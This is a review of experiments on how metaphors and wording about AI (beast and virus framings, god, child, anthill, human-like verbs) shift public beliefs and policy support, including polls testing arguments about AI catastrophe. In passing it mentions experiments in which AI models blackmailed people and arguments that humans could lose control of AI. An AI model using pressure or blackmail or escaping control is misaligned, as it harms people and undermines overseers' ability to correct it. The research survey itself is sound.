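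Categories that look purely technical can also favour one group over another. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain elevator owners bought grain from farmers by grade. The grades were crude, so the owners could mix just enough good grain into a poorer batch for it to qualify for a higher grade and sell for more. The farmers felt robbed, but had trouble organising against a system that seemed so technical. An AI that ranked neighbourhoods by "priority" could cause the same kind of grievance. One purpose of human approval is therefore to make somebody answerable for choices between people. None of the five metaphors brings out this purpose, which remains even if the AI is perfectly aligned.

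This view is weaker on whether AI systems act. Farrell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that large models "simply sample and generate text and images", but allowed that future AI systems might be more like agents. In 2026 Farrell and Shalizi still thought it was a basic mistake to see such models as early versions of agents with their own motives.

By then, AI agents were completing long projects. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, a post on Kapoor and Narayanan's site, describes how Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used Claude agents to build a compiler that could compile the Linux kernel. Rabanser and colleagues, who include Kapoor and Narayanan, criticised Google for not releasing its agents' code, but they counted the project as part of the "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no human help.

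A lighthouse can run unattended for months, so running unattended doesn't show that a system wants anything. But an agent is less like a tool because it chooses its own intermediate steps, and its user may learn about them only afterwards. Farrell and Shalizi could reply that markets also produce results nobody chose, without wanting anything. Even if the grid's AI wants nothing, though, the engineers still need to know which steps it will choose when they stop checking.

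## Experiments on metaphor and policy before AI

A metaphor can fail as an argument and still change what people want done. Psychologists tested this with topics such as crime, policing and elections before they tested it with AI.

In a typical experiment, researchers write two versions of a short text that differ only in the metaphor, give each reader one at random, and ask which policy the reader prefers. If the two groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the metaphor must be the cause. Psychologists call this a framing effect, a change in judgment caused by how an issue is presented. A wording frame changes the words but not the information, while a content frame changes which facts or arguments people read. It is therefore less surprising when a content frame changes their minds.

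### The beast and the virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran the best-known experiments of this kind in *Metaphors We Think With* (2011). They first asked 28 people how to deal with a real beast or virus in a city. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and kill or cage it, while everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. They predicted that readers would treat crime the same way, favoring police and prisons when it was described as a beast, and better schools and less poverty when it was described as a virus.

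In the first experiment, 485 students read about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood. The others read that it was a "virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. Both versions gave the same crime figures. The students then wrote what Addison should do, and two people who didn't know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement and social reform. Four more experiments, each with roughly 170 to 250 Americans recruited online, varied the method.

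| Where readers met "beast" or "virus" | What they did | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" | Named the metaphor as an influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| throughout the text | proposed a solution | 74% | 56% | 3% |
| once, in the first sentence | proposed a solution | 71% | 54% | 7% |
| in a separate task before the text | proposed a solution | 64% | 65% | – |
| once, in the first sentence | picked an issue to investigate | 40% | 22% | 15% |
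| once, in the last sentence | picked an issue to investigate | 31% | 36% | 10% |

In the separate task, readers listed a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a text that contained neither word. Neither this task nor a metaphor in the last sentence had an effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that an early metaphor works by changing how people understand what follows. For example, the one-word versions mention that the city's "defense systems have weakened", which readers might take to mean too few police if crime is a beast and poor social conditions if it is a virus.

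Most readers said the crime figures, not the metaphor, had influenced them. But they may have noticed the metaphor and credited the figures because that sounds more rational. So Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, asked some readers to fill in the missing word in "Crime is a _____". Only 47% could. Those who had forgotten the metaphor chose a policy that matched it about as often as those who remembered it (56% and 54%). This suggests that a metaphor can affect people who don't remember it, though they may have noticed it while reading.

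The 2013 experiments also asked people to choose from a list of policies, which is closer to what voters do. Among 939 readers, 42% of those who read the "beast" metaphor ranked an enforcement policy first, compared with 31% of those who read the "virus" metaphor.

In the 2011 study, the metaphor made more difference than whether someone was a Republican or a Democrat, but other features of an experiment can matter more than the metaphor. Two of the 2013 experiments used the same text and the same five policies, but in one people dragged their choices into a box and in the other they reordered a list. Enforcement was the first choice of 76% of people who used the box and 39% of those who reordered the list. That gap, whatever its cause, was more than three times as large as the metaphor's effect.

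### A failed replication and a reply

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) objected that all the crime texts used a metaphor. If "beast" readers favour enforcement more than "virus" readers, the beast metaphor may have raised support for it, the virus metaphor may have lowered support, or both. So Steen and colleagues added a version that began "Crime is a problem". They also suspected that phrases like "defense systems" continued the metaphor, so they tested each version with and without them.

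One experiment was in Dutch and three were in English. In each, people ranked five policies, and their score was the number of enforcement policies in their top two. None of the four found an effect of the metaphor. The first three, with about 250 people each, could easily have missed a small effect. The fourth had 1,026 people, which gave it roughly an 80% chance of detecting one. The average scores, out of 2, were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem".

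In two of the experiments, people also ranked the policies before reading. They favoured enforcement more afterwards, whichever version they had read, and the American average rose from 0.75 to 1.15. Steen and colleagues suggest that reading about crime is enough to have this effect. However, some of the change may be due to a difference in the questions, since the first was about the country's top ten cities and the second was about one city where crime was soaring.

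Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that "problem" isn't a neutral word. When they asked people how severe each word made crime seem, on a scale of about 100 points, "problem" scored 58, "beast" 80 and "virus" 78. A difference between "beast" and "problem" could therefore come from severity rather than metaphor. This is a fair objection to using "problem" as the control, but it doesn't explain why people who read "beast" gave the same answers as people who read "virus".

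Thibodeau and Boroditsky's main reply was about one of the five policies, "Develop neighborhood watch programs and do more community outreach", which both teams had counted as enforcement. In 2011, 35 raters had placed it at 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), but in 2014 a new group of 242 placed it at 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore counted it as reform, and reanalysed 350 of Steen and colleagues' readers together with 526 new ones. "Virus" seemed to make people *more* favourable to enforcement when the policy was counted as enforcement, but when it was counted as reform, 34.0% chose enforcement after "beast" and 29.6% after "virus".

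The new ratings are a good reason to reclassify the policy, but the result then depends heavily on that policy, which was the first choice of 32% of "virus" readers and 20% of "beast" readers. Expanding welfare and creating jobs, which clearly counts as reform, was more popular after "beast" (24%) than after "virus" (18%), the opposite of what the theory predicts.

The overall gap is also small. If the metaphor made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's statistically significant result for enforcement versus reform came from a model that also included factors such as age, sex and politics. A program had selected that model because it fitted the data best.

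Another experiment in the same paper is better evidence because it left out the disputed policy. Its 521 readers chose between more street patrols and better education. Among "beast" readers, 61% chose patrols, compared with 53% of "virus" readers, a difference that was only just statistically significant by the usual threshold. If that estimate is right, changing the word changes the choice of about one reader in 13. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* also found a difference between beast and virus, and it didn't matter whether the text called crime a beast or only compared it to one.

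The effect is probably real but much smaller than it looked in 2011. By 2015 Thibodeau and Boroditsky themselves put it at 5 to 7 percentage points, while Republicans were 10 to 20 points more likely than other people to choose enforcement.

### How large the effects usually are

*The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002) is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many experiments. It compared metaphorical messages with literal ones and found a correlation of r = 0.07 between reading the metaphor and being persuaded. Later meta-analyses found effects of about the same size. Some report d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary.

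Below, we restate these numbers as the chance that a randomly chosen person who read the metaphor was more persuaded than a randomly chosen person who read the literal version. If metaphors had no effect, that chance would be 50%. The conversion assumes that people's answers roughly follow a bell curve.

| Experiments combined | Effect size | How often the metaphor's reader is more persuaded |
|---|---|---|
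| all topics, up to 2000 | r = 0.07 | 54% |
| all topics, 2001–2015 | r = 0.09 | 55% |
| politics, 2000–2017 | d = 0.11 | 53% |
| politics, metaphorical words only | d = 0.04 | 51% |
| politics, metaphorical concepts only | d = 0.22 | 56% |

The political figures come from 91 experiments with 34,783 people. Experiments on metaphorical words change the wording, for example by describing countries as "under fire" in the euro crisis. Experiments on metaphorical concepts change the way of thinking about the subject. A news story can treat an election as a war without using military words if it concentrates on the candidates' tactics. Such a story is probably also partly a content frame, because it gives readers different information from a story about the candidates' policies. Some of the larger effect of metaphorical concepts may therefore come from the information.

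These averages compare a metaphor with literal language. The "beast" and "virus" metaphors should push people in opposite directions, so they could differ more from each other than either does from a plain description. The same might be true of "child" and "god" as descriptions of AI.

The metaphors in the political experiments also changed beliefs (d = 0.29) more than attitudes (d = 0.10), which included policy preferences. They had no clear effect on what people intended to do. Calling AI an alien might therefore change what people think it is like more easily than it changes which laws they support.

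The true averages may be lower, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. Among the political experiments, the average effect was 0.13 in journal articles but only 0.05 in dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter, although that difference could be due to chance. Small experiments also tended to find larger effects, as we would expect if small experiments that found nothing had gone unpublished. But one check estimated that only one study was missing, and another found no sign that researchers had adjusted their analyses until they got a significant result.

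Preregistration helps with this problem because researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data. Thibodeau and Flusberg (2017), in *Metaphors, Roles, and Controls in Framing Studies*, preregistered an experiment in which 592 people read that police officers were "guardians" of modern communities, that they were "protectors", or read no description. All three groups had nearly the same attitudes to the police.

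"Guardians" did seem to improve liberals' attitudes, but Thibodeau and Flusberg hadn't predicted this and looked for it only after their main prediction failed, so it needs to be tested separately. The experiment was also a fairly weak test of metaphor, because people rated "guardians" only 3.0 and "protectors" 2.4 on a 1-to-5 scale of how metaphorical they were. The ant metaphor, in which a reservoir floods an anthill, would presumably score higher.

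### When metaphors matter more

Metaphors seem to have less effect on people who have already made up their minds. In several of the crime experiments, describing crime as a beast rather than a virus changed the views of Democrats and Independents but not Republicans, who favoured enforcement either way. In an experiment on a carbon charge, Republicans were much more willing to support it when it was called an "offset" than when it was called a "tax", while Democrats supported it under either name. Superintelligence is a newer political subject than crime, so more readers are probably open to persuasion, though not those who have been arguing about it for years.

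Studies disagree about whether metaphors have more or less effect when the subject is unfamiliar. Sopory and Dillard found larger effects for familiar subjects. Steen and colleagues suggest that a metaphor may matter only when readers need it to understand the subject, and most people understand crime without one. The German study also reports that prior knowledge weakens the effect. Superintelligence is unfamiliar to everyone, so Sopory and Dillard's result predicts small effects for it, while the other view predicts larger ones. Experiments about AI could test these predictions.

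In Sopory and Dillard's analysis, the effect rose to r = 0.42 for a single new metaphor that came early in a message about a familiar subject and wasn't developed further. By the measure in the table, the metaphor's reader would be more persuaded about 74% of the time. But the analysis covered only 29 experiments, and few of them can have met all these conditions. "God-like AI" in a headline comes early, but Hawking's anthill came after the claim it illustrated. Neither metaphor is new to people who follow the debate.

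The evidence on developing a metaphor is mixed. Sopory and Dillard found that undeveloped metaphors worked better, while Steen and colleagues found that adding phrases to extend the metaphor made no difference. But in a later experiment, readers of a text that called crime a virus were more willing to support social reforms described as "treatments", and readers of a text that called it a beast were more willing to support "attacking" crime with harsh enforcement. Describing extra police as a "treatment" didn't increase support for them. By the same logic, someone who calls AI our child might gain a little support for safety training by calling it an upbringing, but describing a ban that way probably wouldn't help.

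A metaphor's tone can also affect which policies people support. Raters found "beast" and "virus" about equally severe, so severity is unlikely to explain the difference in their effects. "Demon" and "child" differ much more in severity, so if people who read that AI is a demon wanted stricter laws, the reason might be that they were more frightened.

In a discussion of vaccine metaphors, *Seatbelts and raincoats, or banks and castles* gives the usual explanation of these effects, which is that people use what they know about the source to reason about the target. Someone who thinks of an argument as a war, for example, will try to win it. A metaphor should then affect policy only if its source suggests what to do. "Beast" suggests a policy more clearly than "virus" does, because people also talk about fighting viruses, and raters were less consistent about which policy "virus" implied. "God"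 is more ambiguous still, since Levandowski took it as a reason to worship AI and Hogarth as a reason to slow down. Calling AI a god could therefore change many readers' views in opposite directions, and an experiment could still find no average effect.

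## Experiments that change only how AI is described

Researchers could test whether the five metaphors change people's minds by giving each one to a different group of readers and comparing the groups' views. One group would read that a superintelligence would be a god, others that it would be an alien, a child or a parent, and another that humans would be ants beside it. If anyone has run this experiment, it isn't well known. The closest experiments presented an ordinary chatbot as a toddler, or varied how human an AI system sounded, so they are only indirect evidence about metaphors for superintelligence.

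### The metaphors people choose themselves

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like". It collected nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 groups. The largest were "tool" and "brain", with about 10% each. About 4% of people compared AI to a child, and 141 people, or 1%, compared it to a god. Neither aliens nor ants came up often enough to form a group.

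People who chose these words often meant something different from what writers on superintelligence mean by them. The "child" answers tended to be about learning rather than what parents owe their children. One person called AI a god because it "knows everything", whereas Ian Hogarth uses the word for a power that nobody controls. Another "god" answer came closer to his worry, describing a being that makes decisions on a grand scale without empathy or morality.

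People who compared AI to a god or a brain trusted it more than others did, and people who compared it to a thief trusted it less. These differences remained after Cheng and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, race and how often people used AI. These factors and the date of the survey explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the 20 groups of metaphors raised that to 15%.

This doesn't show that calling AI a god makes anyone trust it. Someone who gets excellent tax advice from a chatbot may start to trust AI and, for the same reason, say that it knows everything. The researchers adjusted for how often people used AI but not for how well it had worked for them. Trust may also come first and lead people to pick a flattering metaphor. Everyone wrote their metaphor before answering the questions about trust, so writing it may have influenced their answers. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge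 that a survey like theirs can't establish causation.

Comparisons of AI to gods and to children both became more common during the survey, and the share of metaphors that made AI sound human rose by 34%. If such descriptions change attitudes, which an experiment can test, their effect may be growing.

### Human-like wording

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) edited published articles into two versions that differed almost only in wording. Some articles were about language models, and others were about the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

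Each person read seven or eight pages and answered questions before and after. A fifth group read unedited warnings about AI, including an interview with Geoffrey Hinton and an account of the experiments in which models blackmailed people. The final sample was 815 Americans with no background in computer science who had passed a reading test.

When an experiment finds no significant difference, the wording may have had no effect, or there may have been too few readers to detect one. Hou and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another and so can support "no effect" as well as "an effect". They treated anything below 3 as inconclusive and anything above 10 as strong evidence.

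| Question | Human-like or plain wording (718 readers) | Before and after the warnings (97 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Could humans lose control of AI? | 7.1 for no effect | 1.5 for no change |
| How responsible is the AI for harm? | 7.3 for no effect | 2.2 for no change |
| How responsible is its developer? | 6.4 for no effect | 3.3 for no change |
| How much can safety testing achieve? | 8.0 for no effect | 37 for a change |
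| Is AI good for society? | 8.2 for no effect | 147,324 for a change |

After reading the warnings, people were less confident in safety testing and viewed AI's impact on society more negatively, by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Human-like wording made little or no difference to any of these views.

The inconclusive result for control probably understates the warnings' effect. Before reading, people said whether they agreed with fairly mild statements, such as that AI can influence opinions. Afterwards they responded to more alarming ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, presumably because the second set was harder to accept. But it fell by only 0.14 points among people who had read the warnings, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 points in the other four groups. The warnings therefore seem to have increased worry about control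 more than reading something neutral did.

The subject of the articles also mattered more than their wording. People who read about language models were roughly 0.4 points more worried about control afterward than people who read about recommendation systems. The difference between readers of the two versions of the same articles was less than 0.1 points.

These results are stronger evidence against a large effect of wording than against a small one. For language models alone, the Bayes factor for control was only 1.9, so the firmer overall result depends heavily on recommendation systems, which few people fear. The Bayes factors also depend on how large an effect Hou and colleagues thought plausible. When they assumed smaller effects, the factor favoring no effect of language-model wording on views of safety testing fell from 3.1 to 1.7. Also, 718 readers are far too few to detect an effect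 as small as that of metaphorical words in the political experiments.

The wording was also fairly mild. People have said for decades that computers "think" and "decide", and many readers may not notice that these are metaphors. They would be more likely to notice a sentence comparing humanity to an anthill. So the experiment is better evidence about everyday language in news articles than about the metaphors that people invent to make an argument.

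### Who gets the blame

An AI company might benefit if people blamed its product instead of the company. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested whether grammar can shift blame in this way. They had 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose advice on treating a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. The other version used the passive and put the AI last, saying that the recommendation was generated by Dr. A.I.

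On average, the grammar made almost no difference. On a scale from 1 to 100, students rated the AI's responsibility at 50 when it was the agent and 49 when it wasn't. They rated the company's responsibility slightly higher when the AI was the agent (72) than when it wasn't (69), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

The effects appeared only in statistical models that accounted for how much experience students said they had with AI. In those models, inexperienced students seemed to blame the AI more when it was the agent, as predicted. Petersen and Almor also report that all the students blamed the company less when the AI was the agent, and that this effect was stronger among more experienced students, whom they had expected to be harder to sway.

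The claim about all the students is hard to reconcile with the averages. When a statistical model allows the effect of wording to vary with experience, its main estimate for wording normally describes people at one level of experience, not everybody. The students were also mostly beginners, and half rated their experience at 10 out of 100 or lower. The two versions differed in more than grammar, because only one called the recommendation an error.

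Hou and colleagues compared nearly six times as many readers and found moderate evidence that wording did not change how people divided responsibility between users, developers and the AI. Their study is better evidence about adults in general, but it doesn't settle whether grammar matters for someone who knows almost nothing about AI and is judging from a single paragraph.

### Toddlers, butlers and companions

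Designers had an earlier reason to study metaphors for AI, because they had to decide how to introduce a chatbot to its users. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Pranav Khadpe and colleagues had 260 people work with a hidden person they thought was a chatbot. The hidden person didn't know how the researchers had described the "chatbot" to each user. Some descriptions, such as "toddler", suggested little competence, and others suggested a lot.

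People rated the chatbot more highly when the metaphor had suggested low competence, probably because they had expected less, even though a human was doing the work every time. But in another of the team's experiments, people who hadn't yet used a system were more eager to try one that sounded competent. Calling a product godlike might therefore attract customers and then disappoint them.

This study comes closest to testing the child metaphor, but it concerned a product that people could try, and nobody can adjust their expectations of a superintelligence by trying one. Users also judged whether they would want to work with the chatbot again, and someone could enjoy working with a "toddler" without thinking that we owe it anything or that it needs less regulation.

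Allison Chen and colleagues compared three other descriptions in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025). They showed 470 people either no video or a short one that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. People who watched the companion video believed more strongly than the others that the models had mental capacities such as intentions and memory. A second experiment with 604 people gave the same result. However, a video about companions naturally covers different uses from a video about tools, so viewers may have been responding to the information about those uses rather than to the word "companion".

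Describing an AI in human terms doesn't always make it seem more trustworthy. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, gave 862 Germans a news article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Half the articles stressed the risks of such systems and half stressed progress. Some described the chatbot in human terms such as empathy, others in machine terms such as precision, and the rest in neither way. For each version, the table gives the difference in trust, on a seven-point scale, from the risk article that used neither description. The figures are estimates for a reader with average knowledge, use and approval of AI.

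| | Neither | Human-like | Machine-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article about risks | 0 | +0.28 | +0.48 |
| Article about progress | +0.43 | +0.31 | +0.43 |

Machine-like wording raised trust by about half a point when the article was about risks and not at all when it was about progress. The smaller gain from human-like wording was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Trust was fairly similar across five of the six articles and lower only for the one that stressed risks and offered no reassuring description. Perhaps readers who already had one reason to trust the chatbot were not swayed by a second.

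Calling a medical chatbot precise and objective is also a factual claim. If true, it is a good reason to trust what the chatbot says about a cough. Readers who trusted the chatbot more may have done so simply because they believed the article.

In a second experiment, 868 people exchanged messages with a chatbot. Some met "Kai", which had a human face and a warm manner, and others met "InfoBot", which had a picture of a chip and stuck to the facts. People felt more of a personal connection with Kai, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but they trusted the two about equally. Silva Luna and colleagues didn't ask about regulation in either experiment. Still, calling AI our child may make people feel closer to it without making them more willing to rely on it.

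### Threat, moral concern and bans

Several of the five metaphors imply that an AI acts for itself, and some also imply that it can feel. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) separated these two ideas in four preregistered experiments with 2,702 Americans. All participants read about Corion, a fictional office assistant. In one version, Corion is autonomous. It can turn itself on and choose its own goals, and when a cool breeze blows in, it stops its calculations to read about wind. In another, Corion is sentient. It feels intense pleasure at the breeze and stays content for hours. Other participants read that Corion could do none of this.

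Corion's boss then blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. Readers answered two sets of questions about how people should treat AIs, which the table combines as "moral concern". They also said how harmful they thought AI might be and whether they supported bans on advanced AI.

| Experiment | Capacity | Moral concern | Perceived harm | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (254 people) | autonomy | up | up | no clear change |
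| 2 (256 people) | sentience | up on one measure of two | up | up |
| 3 (741 people) | autonomy | up on one measure of two | up | no clear change |
| 3 (741 people) | sentience | up | no clear change | down |
| 4 (1,451 people) | autonomy | up | up | no clear change |
| 4 (1,451 people) | sentience | up | no clear change | no clear change |

Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in every experiment that varied it. Sentience raised moral concern more than autonomy did in the two experiments that varied both, though by a narrower margin in the larger one. A Corion with either capacity got more moral concern than one with neither, but adding the second capacity made little difference.

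The results for sentience are good evidence that moral concern and fear can change independently. In experiments 3 and 4, readers of the sentient version cared more about how people treat AIs but were no more afraid of them. Persuading people that an AI can suffer therefore doesn't necessarily change how dangerous they think it is.

Experiment 2 is the exception, and it suggests how a metaphor might work. Its readers learned only whether Corion could feel. Those told that it could feel rated its autonomy about 37 points higher out of 100, though the description hadn't mentioned autonomy. In the later experiments, readers learned about autonomy separately, and sentience no longer made AI seem more harmful. So people in experiment 2 may have been worried by the autonomy they had inferred. Experiment 3 also took place after ChatGPT had become familiar, which might explain the change instead.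 The word "child" could have a similar effect, because children both feel and become independent. It might increase both sympathy and fear, even if the writer intended only sympathy.

The evidence that fear and support for bans move separately is weaker than it looks. In every experiment, people who thought AI more harmful were considerably more likely to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. Yet autonomy raised perceived harm without clearly raising support for bans. In experiment 1, it raised perceived harm by d = 0.28, and the correlation was 0.51. If extra fear increases support for bans in line with the correlation, support should have risen by about 0.28 × 0.51 = 0.14. It rose by 0.12, too little to be statistically significant with 254 people.

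In experiment 4 the effect on perceived harm was about d = 0.11, so by the same reasoning support for bans should rise by about 0.06. That is too small to detect reliably even with 1,451 people. The experiments therefore show that making an AI sound autonomous doesn't greatly increase support for bans, but fear may still influence policy.

The policy questions also fit the story poorly. One asked about a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans, which a story about an overworked office assistant gives readers little reason to reconsider. A reader alarmed by Corion might want an independent audit or a reliable off switch, and questions about bans wouldn't capture that.

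All four experiments changed the facts as well as the words. An assistant that can turn itself on at any time is harder to control, so readers had a reason to be more worried. A metaphor is less explicit. Someone who reads that AI is an alien has to work out which capacities the writer has in mind, and readers may reach different conclusions.

### Definitions and thoughts of God

A definition can also change what people think AI is. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) compared several definitions. Before reading one, people tended to describe AI as an imitation of human intelligence, something humans design, computation, or a sentient and autonomous being. Afterwards, 21% said their understanding had changed. The two most effective definitions made people more likely to understand that AI detects patterns in data, and less likely to dwell on whether it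 is conscious. But these effects may be ordinary learning, since a definition that mentions patterns in data gives people a fact they can repeat.

Experimenters can also prompt people to think about God without describing AI as a god. In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (2023), Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright reported that people prompted this way were more willing to consider an AI's recommendations, on subjects from food to investments. They argued that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes, so human advice loses some of its advantage over a machine's.

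This result is uncertain because experiments that prompt people to think about God have often failed to replicate. The study also didn't test the god metaphor. Karataş and Cutright considered whether people accept AI because it seems mysterious in the way God does, but their data didn't support this. If their own explanation is right, a sermon that never mentions AI could make a churchgoer more open to a chatbot's advice, while a newspaper column that calls AI a god to warn readers about it might not.

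### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different outcomes. Descriptions of Corion strongly affected beliefs about Corion itself. In experiment 1, readers of the autonomous version rated Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100, while readers of the other version rated it at 12. The descriptions had much smaller effects on beliefs about how harmful AI in general might be, and their effects on support for bans were smaller still or inconsistent. Each of these outcomes is further than the last from what the descriptions were about. In the political experiments, effects were also larger on beliefs than on attitudes.

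The length of the text may matter too. The students who read about Dr. A.I. had only one paragraph, so a verb made up a noticeable part of what they knew. In the crime experiments, the single word "beast" or "virus" also came in a very short text. The people who read seven or eight pages about language models met many more human-like verbs, but they also learned how the systems work and could judge by that. This explanation is only a guess, because nobody has varied the length of a text about AI while keeping everything else the same.

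New information probably matters most. Verbs that added no facts had almost no effect in the most careful test, but people did respond to warnings about catastrophe and to lists of what Corion could do. This distinction is hard to apply to the five metaphors because they usually come with an argument. Hawking, for example, compared us to ants and also explained that someone can flood an anthill without malice, which is new information to a reader who hadn't thought of it before.

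An experiment could separate the effect of the ant metaphor from that of the argument it illustrates by giving everyone the argument. One group would read that a superintelligence might destroy us without hating us, because we were in the way of something it wanted. Another would read the same sentence followed by the anthill comparison. If the second group were more worried, the comparison must have made the difference, but a third group would have to read about an equally vivid accident instead to test whether any memorable example would have the same effect.

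If metaphors for AI have about the same effect as metaphors in politics, around d = 0.1, the experiment would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing all five metaphors with a plain description would take about 9,400 people, roughly 13 times as many as Hou and colleagues had for their test of human-like wording.

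## Experiments that change what people are told about AI risk

People usually meet a metaphor for superintelligence as part of an argument, so experiments on how arguments about AI change opinion are relevant. Several teams have given people different arguments, headlines or articles about AI and then asked how dangerous they think it is. These texts differ in content as well as wording, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of a metaphor. If readers worry more after an argument that AI would be a "second species", the phrase may have frightened them or the reasoning may have convinced them.

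The studies show how much people's opinions change when they learn something about AI risk. Some also included policy questions, so we can check whether people who become more worried also want stricter rules.

### Ten arguments and one about music

Katja Grace, who wrote the essay on trading with ants, and Nathan Young ran a set of polls in 2024 that come closest to testing the five metaphors. They had collected ten arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, and wondered whether the ones they found weakest would also fail to convince the public. About 570 Americans took part across four rounds, 500 of them in the main one.

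Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to wipe out humanity or take away most of humanity's power. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. Two of the arguments resemble metaphors in this debate. "Second species" is the argument that building a superintelligence is like creating a cleverer species that could displace us. "Inferiority" is the argument that people would lose control to much more capable systems, which would put people in roughly the ants' position. Grace and Young gave a control group a text introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

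In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average, a small change in a group whose average estimate was 24%. This change may be due to chance. If the people who changed their estimates were equally likely to raise or lower them, a gap this large would occur about one time in 15.

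The most effective arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of control. One was that people who agree today on what is good might, if they had far more power, choose futures that others would find catastrophic. The others concerned dangerous tools and events moving too fast for anyone to steer. "Second species", "inferiority" and an argument about capable AIs with the wrong goals all ranked lower. In this poll, then, presenting AI as a rival being was not the best way to alarm people. But only about 45 people read each argument, so if a third of them changed their estimate, its rank depended on about 16 people.

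The music text produced the most awkward result. It described no danger, yet it raised risk estimates more than two of the real arguments did, ranking third from last. People also rated it the third most compelling argument. They may have done so because, as one reader of the results pointed out, it is quite a good argument that AI will contribute to music.

The design also mattered a lot. In the first round, Grace and Young printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. They left the counterarguments out of the main round. People also gave lower estimates when they chose from a set of ranges than when they typed a number or used a slider. The argument from expert opinion did worst, probably because it included experts' risk estimate of around 5%, which was lower than many readers' first guess.

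Grace called this a "small and scrappy poll", done to satisfy their own curiosity without careful analysis or error checking. Grace also found many of the answers hard to make sense of. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. The polls are a reason to run a larger experiment, but we can't tell from them which kind of argument works best.

### Promises and warnings

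In an older experiment, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman and colleagues (2021) gave some Americans a one-sentence message about AI. One group read a "social progress" message, that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Another read a "Pandora's box" message, that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". The second message didn't mention a box, so it tested a warning and not a metaphor. Afterwards 59% of the first group supported developing AI, compared with 55% of the second and 58% of people who had read neither message.

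Some participants also saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films. The pictures had no effect by themselves, but they did influence opinion when combined with the text. This is modest evidence that frightening imagery has little effect without an accompanying claim. The experiment took place before ChatGPT's release, when most people had little experience of AI that could hold a conversation, so people may react differently now.

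Longer messages have had larger effects. In May 2024 Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen had about 3,000 Americans read a short definition of AI, which for some was followed by a mock news article of just over 400 words. One article described AI's benefits and the other its risks, and both covered the same subjects. On education, for example, the benefits article promised teaching tailored to each student, while the risks article warned that students might never learn to write. The results appeared in *Science Communication* in 2025.

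On a seven-point scale, the article about benefits made people expect AI's effects on daily life to be 0.4 points better, and the article about risks made them expect effects 0.8 points worse. Support for developing AI rose by 0.24 points after the benefits article and fell by 0.67 after the risks article. The researchers report the same two figures for a different question, whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a misprint. Bad news therefore had a larger effect than good news, though the risks article may simply have been more convincing.

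The comparison with the control group has a flaw. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so the groups that read articles may have contained more patient people. This can't easily explain the 1.2-point gap between readers of the two articles, because the same cutoff applied to both.

Neither article was mainly about superintelligence. They dealt with jobs, health care, public safety and schools, which people can picture without a metaphor.

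### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics of talk about extinction often say it distracts from the harm AI already does. If they are right, the ant and god metaphors would be harmful even if the arguments behind them were sound. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the critics' claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

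Participants read five headlines, each with an opening passage. Depending on the group, all five were about AI's threat to humanity's existence, AI's present harms, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style.

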